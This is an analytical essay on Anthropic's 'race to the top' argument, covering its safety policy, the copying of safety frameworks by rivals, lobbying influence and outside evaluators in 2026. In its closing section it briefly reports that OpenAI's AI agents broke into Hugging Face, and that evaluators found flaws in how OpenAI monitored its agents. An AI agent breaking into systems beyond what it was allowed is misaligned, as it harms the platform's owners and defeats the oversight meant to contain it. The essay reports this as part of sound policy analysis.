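# The race-to-the-top argument: does building frontier AI give a safety-focused lab influence over policy?

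## What the race-to-the-top argument claims

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "race to the top" to describe competition in which one company's safety practices push rivals to match them. The idea responds to an older worry about a "race to the bottom", in which companies competing to sell powerful AI may skimp on safety because careful companies lose time and customers to careless ones. Amodei accepts that this pressure is real but argues that competition can also improve safety, once one company has shown that careful development is possible and the others have reason to fear looking worse. Anthropic uses the argument to explain why it builds some of the most advanced AI in the world even though its leaders think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

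The argument also extends to law and government policy, which Anthropic tries to shape. Its leaders believe they have more influence over policy when the company is large and its models are among the best. This belief matters because keeping up with the most capable developers costs many billions of dollars and, as Amodei concedes, speeds up the whole field. To justify doing so, a safety-minded company needs to gain something that it could not have gained by spending less and building less capable models.

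### The company, its models and its safety policy

Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Its seven founders left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at the end of 2020. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been vice president of research there and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He explained the departure in March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the group had measured how AI systems improve as developers add computing power and data, and had concluded that the technology would matter enormously for the economy and national security. They did not think OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building it well.

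Jared Kaplan, another founder, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that Anthropic's founders discussed early on whether to rely on philanthropy and whether to do only safety research. Some wanted a nonprofit, but he and Amodei thought it wiser to keep their options open. They chose a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' returns. According to The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the plan for Anthropic's stock market listing gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on key matters, while an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the directors. These arrangements allow Anthropic's leaders to give up profit for safety but do not oblige them to.

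The company has grown very fast. In July 2023 Vox put its valuation at $4.1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that by October 2026 estimates were as high as $2 trillion, and that revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. A near-frontier lab is a developer whose models trail the best by some months but remain commercially useful. The line between frontier and near-frontier moves with every release, so a company must keep improving its models to stay at the frontier. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that a continuous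 run of overlapping releases is "inherent" to staying at the frontier.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its published framework for applying stronger safeguards to models with more dangerous capabilities, using graded levels like those in laboratory biosafety. In the version that Bloomberg Businessweek described, a level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be little more useful than what a search engine could find. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. If a model reached level 3, Anthropic had to strengthen its defences against theft and misuse. Until then, it had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or withhold it. In February 2025, staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, might be this dangerous. They offered to finish the tests in 72 hours, but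 Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared.

### From a case for research to a case for influence

*Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic's first full defence of its strategy, justified large models mainly as research material and had little to do with rivals. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how both change with size. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, producing convincing evidence of it would also require large models. Buying access as a customer would not be enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need the model itself. Kaplan told Vox a few months later that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the difficulty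 of running such experiments.

Governments had a small part in that account. Anthropic hoped that its research would inform policymakers. If AI safety proved unsolvable, it planned to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could act. It also acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety might hasten the spread of dangerous technology. It wanted to avoid a world in which careful researchers worked only with systems *far behind* the frontier. A lab near the frontier could meet that modest standard.

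In November 2024, Amodei described the race to the top as an attempt to push the rest of the industry by setting an example, so that every company could be "the good guy" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He cited interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic funded this work for three or four years with no commercial use for it. Some rivals then took it up because the results inspired them, and others because they did not want to seem less responsible. Amodei also asked people who had joined Anthropic for its interpretability work to tell the employers they had turned down why, and those employers soon had interpretability teams of their own. Each time this happened, Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find a new practice to lead with, as Amodei intended.

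That story depends on a lab's reputation and on rivals who want the same people. It doesn't clearly depend on having the best model. A lab far from the frontier might attract fewer of those people, but Amodei did not make that argument in the interview.

At the Council on Foreign Relations he added the RSP to his examples and said the other companies had followed suit within months. He also called the years since the split from OpenAI almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But if rivals copied Anthropic, as he says, then OpenAI's conduct since 2020 already reflects Anthropic's influence and cannot show what would have happened without that influence.

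The link to policy became explicit more slowly. In the summer of 2025, Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growing weight would help him influence the industry's direction. The plainest statement is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic wrote that commercial success lets it do research on frontier models and have more impact on wider trends, "including policy issues and industry norms", and that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

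*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) marked a shift by calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei restated the founding aim of showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and of making safety something on which AI companies compete. But competition alone could not achieve his plan. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and he wrote that some kinds of coordination on pace would need government support. Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus. After a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) that Anthropic will not pace the frontier by itself.

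The argument now depends on governments far more than in 2023. A good example may be enough to spread practices that are easy for rivals to adopt, such as having an interpretability team or publishing a policy. Slowing down is much harder, and a company that does it alone may fall behind. If example can't spread the harder practices, laws have to require them, and then it matters a great deal whether a frontier lab can influence those laws.

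### What Amodei wrote in October and November 2026

In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its mission. Mowshowitz reprinted Amodei's reply in his newsletter, thezvi. Amodei wrote that he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. He did not say which experiences he meant, but he listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business. Several were political, including support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, and public advocacy for a government power to block model releases.

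These are costly signals, actions that show sincerity because they require sacrifices that someone insincere would be unlikely to make. They are decent evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but they don't show whether its position at the frontier made lawmakers more willing to listen.

Calvin's own list included Anthropic's comment, after that autumn's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better. The comment is much stronger than anything in Amodei's essays. Taken literally, it would mean that every developer except the leader is wasting its effort.

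The fullest account comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He starts from the idea that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He argues that a company that chose well could reduce the risk from everybody's models. Other developers could adopt the safety methods it published, its practices would attract talented people and so encourage rivals to match it, and its detailed public analyses of risk would improve society's oversight. The company could also advocate carefully for what he calls societal guardrails. He writes that the result would be less risk overall than if Anthropic did not exist.

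In Amodei's account, a company in a race to the top shows by its own conduct that careful methods are workable, and relies on "market-like forces" to spread them to its competitors. He distinguishes this from a common misreading, in which the race is to build safe AI before someone else builds dangerous AI. He also generalizes from the story of the recruits, saying that once a few candidates have told other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

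Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others up "with more force", but he grants that a company in front also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that, contrary to what he calls a common assumption, the mechanism still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. He acknowledges that Anthropic has managed the tension between pulling others up and speeding up the field imperfectly and has made many mistakes, but he holds that its record supports the strategy overall.

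He doesn't say how large the difference is. If the leader has only slightly more influence than a company six months behind, the trailing company gets most of the influence and does less to speed up the race. If the leader has several times more influence, the extra speed might be worth it. His phrases "hugely more effective" in October and "just doesn't work quite as powerfully" in November suggest rather different answers, although the first was about being at the frontier and the second about being in front.

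The essay is also much clearer about companies than about governments. In September, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist complained in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* that Amodei wanted a "pre-eminent" Anthropic to pull the ecosystem along but never explained how racing harder would make anyone safer. In November, Amodei explained how a leader might influence its rivals, but not why a legislature should listen more to the developer of the best model than to that of the third best.

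### Three claims that need separating

The race-to-the-top argument contains at least three claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false. Anthropic's defenders and critics often treat them as one.

- **The research claim** is that safety research needs frontier models. It is about what scientists can learn, and it would hold even if no rival or official ever listened to them.
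- **The example claim** is that one company's good practice changes what its rivals do. It works through recruits, customers and reputation.
- **The leverage claim** is that frontier standing gives a lab leverage over governments.

Leverage here means the ability to change another party's decision because that party would lose something by refusing. For example, a lab has leverage over a defence agency that accepts its terms to avoid losing a tool the agency relies on. Influence is broader because it also includes persuasion, as when a senator takes a lab's advice because the lab knows the subject. A university might have persuaded the same senator.

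Only the leverage claim is about policy, and evidence for the other two claims does not support it. If every AI company now had an interpretability team because Anthropic had one first, that would support the example claim, but it would not be evidence that Anthropic influences what Congress does.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

With the leverage claim in its place, the whole argument runs as follows.

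1. Several developers will build frontier models whether or not a safety-focused lab joins them.
2. How dangerous those models are depends on how the developers behave and on the rules that governments set.
3. A lab can reach the frontier and stay there while keeping stricter safety practices than its rivals.
4. Frontier standing gives the lab things that governments and rivals want or cannot ignore: revenue, the most capable models, and early knowledge of what those models can do.
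5. Because of these things, governments and rivals adopt better rules and practices than they would if the lab trailed the frontier or did not exist.
6. The risk that those rules and practices remove is greater than the risk that the lab adds by speeding up the race and by yielding to commercial pressure.

Conclusion: a safety-focused lab lowers the total risk from AI by building frontier models.

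Premises 2, 3 and 4 are factual claims that anyone can check, at least roughly, against what companies have done, what they have earned and who has bought their models. Premises 1, 5 and 6 are counterfactual. They compare the actual world with one in which the lab was not at the frontier or never existed. Nobody can observe that other world, so the evidence for these premises is always indirect.

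Premise 5 contains two comparisons, and Amodei uses both. One is with a world that has no Anthropic, and the other, in his footnote, is with an Anthropic that is not in the lead. These can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a state passes a safety law that Anthropic supported. If the legislature would have passed the same text on the advice of academics and campaigners, Anthropic added nothing. If it needed one serious AI company to call the rules workable, Anthropic's existence mattered, but a near-frontier lab would have served just as well. The law counts in favour of building frontier models only if lawmakers would have ignored any company behind the frontier. A third possible comparison is with the purely research-minded nonprofit that some of the founders wanted, which would probably have had the least commercial weight of all.

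Premise 1 is in slight tension with premise 5, because it assumes that rivals will keep developing AI regardless of what others do, while premise 5 assumes that they will change their conduct to keep up with Anthropic. Both can hold if rivals will change how they build but not whether they build or how fast. But then imitation would not slow them down, and premise 6 would be harder to satisfy without government action. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted on his writing, made a similar point to Bloomberg Businessweek. He credited Anthropic's leaders with good faith on safety but doubted that this changes the structural situation of companies in a race.

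### The channels of influence

Premises 4 and 5 leave open how frontier standing would turn into better policy. Anthropic's statements and conduct point to seven channels.

Imitation by rivals affects policy indirectly, because once several companies follow a practice, a legislator can require it without asking the industry for anything new. State lawmakers can then write such practices into law, and a developer's support weakens the objection that nobody could comply. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. At the federal level, the company offers its own proposals, as Amodei did in both essays on pacing.

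Government purchasing is the clearest case of leverage, because an agency that depends on a model loses something if the supplier withdraws it. The agency also has leverage, since it can switch suppliers or punish the current one. Disclosing new capabilities can also give a developer influence, because the first to build a model with a dangerous skill can show officials what is coming before anyone else can. Amodei's example is Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, which Anthropic had in February 2026 and restricted to a limited set of partners until June so that they could repair their defences.

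The remaining two channels involve money. The first is political spending, where a lab uses its revenue to fund lobbying and election campaigns. The second is commercial reward. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors it hopes the market will pay for reliable and trustworthy AI. If it does, caution helps finance everything else, and rivals gain a selfish reason to copy that caution.

Some of these channels depend more on having a frontier model than others. Disclosure depends on it almost by definition, since a lab that trails has few new dangers to reveal. Purchasing depends on it only where the second-best model will not do the job. A legislature that wants a company to vouch for a bill may accept any credible developer, and a campaign donation buys the same advertising however capable the donor's models are.

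## How the claim can be tested

A lab's record of wins and losses is a poor guide to its influence. AI laws could be scored for strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10. If a frontier lab asks for a 6 and the legislature passes a 6 that it would have passed anyway, the lab has had no influence, however hard it lobbied. If the lab asks for an 8 in another state and gets a 4, it has still moved the law by two points if opposition from other companies would otherwise have led the legislature to settle on a 2.

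Influence is the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, likewise treats influence as a causal relation between what a group wants and what happens. When opposing groups each spend part of their effort cancelling the other's, political scientists call it counteractive lobbying. Dür adds that a group which shaped a proposal before its publication may have no reason to lobby later, so a lack of lobbying while the legislature considers the proposal does not show that nobody had influence.

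### Four comparisons

Four comparisons come close to parts of the counterfactual.

For a company deciding whether to build the best models, the most important comparison is between a frontier lab and a near-frontier lab. The closest thing to a direct test is an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), which follows the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Until June 2023, lawmakers insisted on strict duties for general-purpose models despite heavy lobbying by multinationals such as Google and Microsoft. Then smaller European developers, including Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, lobbied through their own governments, and the provisional deal of December 2023 dropped many of the strict provisions. Wang credits the smaller firms' access, officials' trust in their information, and values closer to the EU's own.

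This is one student's reading of one negotiation. The multinationals also wanted lighter rules, so their earlier lobbying may have taken time to work. Still, the case suggests that a government may listen to a company because it is local rather than because its models are the best. The influence in this case also weakened the rules.

Any frontier lab has revenue, capable models and early knowledge of new dangers, so comparing a safety-focused lab with the others shows what its concern for safety adds. If OpenAI or Google would have asked for the same law, Anthropic's presence made little difference. If they use similar leverage to oppose the law, the effects may cancel out.

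Counting policy victories would be an unfair test of influence, because a lab that wants new rules has a harder task than one that wants none, which gets its way whenever Congress does nothing. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, in a system strongly biased towards the status quo.

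Groups that don't build models, such as evaluators, academics and campaigners, provide a third comparison. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law.

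A count of citations would largely miss a frontier lab's special asset, which is its knowledge of its own unreleased models. A lab can also supply evidence without changing a rule. Tran and colleagues discuss Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The last comparison is between the same lab when it is behind and when it is ahead. This keeps the company's founders and aims roughly constant, and it is probably what Amodei had in mind when he said he had learned repeatedly that the race to the top works better from the frontier. But almost everything else changed, including the company's size and the politics of AI. For example, in his reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that a government power to block model releases was at or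 beyond the edge of acceptable debate in June 2026, and that opinion had since shifted.

Size alone might explain some of the change. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. If governments look after economically important organizations without being asked, a very large near-frontier company would benefit too.

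### What each channel predicts

Each of the seven channels needs its own test, because the same event can be good evidence for one and irrelevant to another.

| Channel | What the theory predicts | What would count against it | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation by rivals | Rivals adopt the lab's practices soon after it does, including costly ones, and do so faster when it leads | Rivals copy only cheap practices, or copy trailing labs just as readily | Expected laws and shared technical problems push every lab the same way |
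| State law | A bill moves towards the lab's position once the lab gets involved, and its support wins over doubtful legislators | The lab's involvement changes neither text nor votes, or a trailing lab achieves as much | The bill had the votes already, and the lab backed a likely winner |
| Government purchasing | An agency accepts terms it dislikes because no other model will do | The agency switches supplier or punishes the lab at little cost to itself | The agency had no wish to do what the terms forbid |
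| Disclosure of new capabilities | Officials act soon after the lab reveals a danger, and their action addresses that danger | Officials ignore the lab, or respond as strongly to a warning from an evaluator | A rival's model or a real attack would have prompted the same action within months |
| Federal lawmaking | Congress takes up the lab's proposals even where other frontier labs object | Congress takes only the parts that the whole industry wants | Public alarm moved Congress, and the lab proposed what was already likely to pass |
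| Political spending | Revenue from frontier models pays for campaigns that change votes | Equal sums from donors with no models achieve as much | Donors choose candidates who already agree with them or were going to win |
| Commercial reward | Customers choose the lab because it is cautious, and rivals copy the caution to compete | Customers leave for less restrictive models | Customers want the most capable model and accept the caution that comes with it |

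Dubach argues in a 2026 blog post, *Two Anthropics*, that similar safety frameworks at rival labs do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the labs faced the same regulatory pressure. Adoption dates help distinguish the two explanations, because a practice that rivals adopted before any law was expected is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than one they adopted just before a legal deadline.

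In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different problem with Amodei's story about recruits. He worries that candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that other employers then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Those employers would still have copied it, but they might drop it once they noticed their mistake.

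Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying. That finding is about lobbying in general, and a very large sum spent on one subject could work differently, but it is a reason not to assume that political spending changes policy.

### How much one policy shift can show

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far an event should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses: either frontier standing matters to policy, or it does not. Suppose someone finds them equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A government then shifts its policy towards what the lab wanted. Suppose this shift had a probability of 0.6 if frontier standing matters and 0.3 if it does not. These numbers are invented for illustration. The rule is:

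new odds = prior odds × (probability of the shift if standing matters ÷ probability of the shift if it does not)

The new odds are 1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.3) = 2, or 2 to 1 in favour of frontier standing, which is a probability of about 67%. If the shift had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57, and the probability would have fallen from 50% to about 36%. That would be evidence against the theory, but far from a refutation.

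A serious accident caused by an AI system shortly before the shift would be a strong rival explanation. Assume the accident has a 0.5 chance of producing the shift by itself, whether or not frontier standing matters. The shift then fails to happen only if neither the accident nor the other causes produce it, so the probability of the shift is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80 if standing matters and 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65 if it does not. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 2 to about 1.23, and the probability that standing matters is only 55%. If the accident had a 0.8 chance of producing the shift, the ratio would be about 1.07, and the shift would be almost no evidence that standing matters.

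Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals rather than with the general claim that it is false. "Frontier standing does not matter" could mean that campaigners would have won alone, that a near-frontier lab would have done as well, or that an accident forced the government to act. The policy shift has a different probability under each of these rivals, so nobody can defend an estimate such as 0.3 without saying which one it assumes.

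They also suggest measuring evidence in decibels, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Reaching that level would take ten independent policy shifts, each with a ratio of 2, and policy shifts are rarely independent. If one state copies another's law, the second law was likely under either hypothesis, so it adds very little evidence.

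An unlikely event can be much better evidence than an ordinary victory. Suppose a bill gains an unusual clause that only one lab had asked for and that other frontier labs opposed. This might have a 0.2 chance if standing matters and a 0.02 chance if it does not. The ratio is 10, so this one clause is stronger evidence than three ordinary victories combined.

### How researchers measure influence

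Process tracing, one of three main methods Dür describes, uses documents and interviews to follow the steps from a group's request to the final decision. It tends to underestimate influence because researchers can miss steps that left no record.

Records of AI policymaking often don't show how outside comments affected the result. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how three governments used public comments on AI. A US agency said it had listened to concerns about open models, but its report did not show how the comments had affected it. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. Australia did better, matching public concerns to particular measures. An expert working group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for the state and received more than 60 responses to its draft. Academia,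 industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, but the group summarized the responses without naming who had said what, so an outsider cannot use the summary to trace a change to a particular lab.

Another method is to ask people which groups influenced a policy. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress the people they represent, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* drew on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom said the industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which questions officials take up. The interviews are useful evidence of what informed people believe, but they do not establish what the companies achieved.

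Amodei's statement that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 is evidence of the same kind. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that someone made a statement as the evidence, and asking how likely they were to make it under each hypothesis. A chief executive would probably claim a key role whether the company's part was decisive or merely helpful, so the claim should change the odds only a little. If an opponent of the bill blamed Anthropic for its passage, that would be stronger evidence.

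The third method, preference attainment, compares the outcome with what each group wanted. It can detect influence exercised in secret, but it tends to overestimate influence because it also counts groups that got what they wanted by luck. It also depends on knowing what a group really wants. Published proposals, like the one on model testing that Anthropic released with Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy, at least record a position in advance. But public positions can be strategic. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a study of submissions to the EU's consultation on AI rules, warns that organizations with poor access to officials may amplify their concerns in public.

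*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that assessments of success also depend on whether researchers consider the reversion point, the policy that applies if no deal is reached. In the earlier example, the lab that wanted an 8 and got a 4 looks unsuccessful by its distance from 8 and fairly successful by its distance from 0. Measuring its influence requires comparing the 4 with the 2 that the legislature would otherwise have passed. The same problem affects comparisons with campaigners, because a group that demands a complete ban will usually end up far from the final law, even if its pressure moved the law more than anyone else's did.

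Dür recommends combining methods whose biases run in opposite directions. Even then, influence over the agenda is hard to detect because it occurs before there is a bill to compare with what anyone wanted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looked for this influence by identifying the assumptions about AI that dominated six US Senate hearings, with 21 witnesses, in 2023 and 2024. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a project in which researchers read 100 news stories and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies rather than people. One of the researchers cautioned that they could not show that attempts at capture caused citizens to lose power. Both projects examined the industry broadly, so neither can separate the influence of a leading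 lab from that of a trailing one.

### One company and few events

Anthropic is the main example of a safety-focused frontier lab, so researchers can't average out its peculiarities across a large sample of labs. It has taken part in only a handful of major policy decisions, and several happened within months of each other, while models, public opinion and the company's revenue were changing quickly.

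The most important negotiations are often private, and those that become public are not a representative sample. Dür points out that case studies favour decisions with a lot of conflict, because those attract attention. Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon in February 2026 was such a conflict. An agency quietly accepting a lab's terms because it needed the model would be better evidence of leverage, but the agency would have little reason to announce it. A lab that gave way would also have little reason to publicise that.

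## Whether rivals copy safety practices

Amodei has described imitation by rivals in more detail than any other channel of influence. In his account, a lab adopts a visible safety practice, and recruits, customers or journalists begin to favour the lab for it. Rivals then lose people or look worse by comparison, so they adopt the practice too.

Amodei's main example is hiring. He says he asks new recruits to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X", where X is some responsible practice. This is harder for a rival to ignore than a press release because it comes from someone the rival wanted to hire. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and decentralized. Those qualities also make it hard to check, since the conversations are private and the evidence for them is mostly his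 own account.

Labs also have a legal reason to lead by example instead of agreeing on standards among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that US competition law may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help. A pact to pause development, for example, might look like an agreement to restrict output. Labs can follow a rival's example without making any such agreement.

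One weakness of this mechanism is that a rival can satisfy recruits and journalists by matching only what they can see. Someone comparing job offers can easily find out whether a company has a safety policy, but not whether the policy would stop a dangerous release. If Amodei's account is right, the visible part of a practice should therefore spread faster than its substance.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

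A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe dangers and adding safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its RSP, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accuses the company of abandoning a promise in the RSP, but it also describes the policy as the first of its kind and says other leading companies adopted similar ones.

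The table shows how long the others took. The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked seven experts to judge companies on evidence up to June 2026.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | B- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | C |
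| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | C- |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 (draft), 23 (final) | D |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | 18 or fewer | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | More than 32 | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | None by June 2026 | More than 32 | F |

Amodei's statement that other companies followed within months fits OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it fits Meta and xAI less well. The companies that published earlier also received higher grades. This may be because companies that cared more about safety published sooner and wrote more, so the pattern doesn't show that Anthropic's influence faded with time.

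The main alternative explanation is that governments asked for these documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework and xAI its draft that month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three frameworks in August 2024 and had found nine more by March 2025 (METR, 2025).

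The list of signatories also supports this explanation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published no framework and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower. These add up to all twenty signatories, so every company with a framework on METR's list had also signed the Seoul commitments. If Anthropic's example alone were enough, some company outside the pledge would probably have followed it. However, the main candidates are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which may care less about the recruits and journalists Anthropic can reach.

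OpenAI's framework came out five months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain it. The framework is therefore the best evidence of imitation here, although governments were also influencing companies' safety policies during this period. In autumn 2023, the UK government published a policy paper that encouraged companies to release their safety policies and suggested what these might contain.

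METR, an evaluator rather than a frontier lab, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to try it, which showed that a serious developer would accept such a policy. The summit may then have helped to spread that example, since governments find it easier to ask companies for something that a few of them already do. On this reading, Anthropic's example mattered, but so did METR's proposal, and governments were needed to reach most of the industry.

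Anthropic also probably did not need the best model. The best-known success of the race to the top began in September 2023, when Anthropic's Claude 2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI still published a framework within three months. This fits better with Amodei's footnote that the mechanism still works for a company that is not in the lead than with his remark that it is "hugely more effective" at the frontier.

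### What the rivals copied

The frameworks vary much more than their shared name suggests. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve companies described safeguards for deployed models, some kind of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A company that doesn't do this can underestimate how dangerous its model is.

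Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

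That figure is a useful measure of how far imitation has gone. The typical company scored a third of what it could have by copying its peers. Anthropic, the leader, could have gained 20 points the same way, so it has also been slow to copy. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Companies have been especially slow to copy arrangements that would constrain their own executives. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on having a senior executive in charge of risk, giving Anthropic 75%, three others 25% and the remaining eight zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. One explanation is that few recruits ask about risk officers, while a chief executive may not want a colleague with the authority to object to a release. Expense is a less likely explanation, because a large AI company can easily afford a risk officer.

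Imitation can also lower standards. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic did so in a February 2026 revision of the RSP, and one of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several companies judged their risks relative to their competitors', which could let them all relax their standards together.

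### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, whether or not its rivals did. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted shortly afterwards that his company would do the same. Outlook India reported a more guarded response from Elon Musk of xAI, who supported the call to slow frontier AI development. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

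The promise came within hours, which fits the race-to-the-top argument, but OpenAI did not announce agreements with evaluators until 16 November, 65 days later. In 2023 it had taken about 90 days to produce a whole safety framework. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and at least level with it in 2026, so the theory predicts faster imitation the second time. OpenAI did move faster, but the difference is small, and much else had changed.

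Altman had strong reasons to promise outside scrutiny that week whatever Anthropic did, because OpenAI was under heavy pressure of its own. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and lawmakers in both parties responded.

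OpenAI had also tried something similar before Anthropic made its pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had a researcher inside the company to test how well it monitored its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes terms that favoured OpenAI. The company received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

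Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, was not very convincing either, since Anthropic would pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

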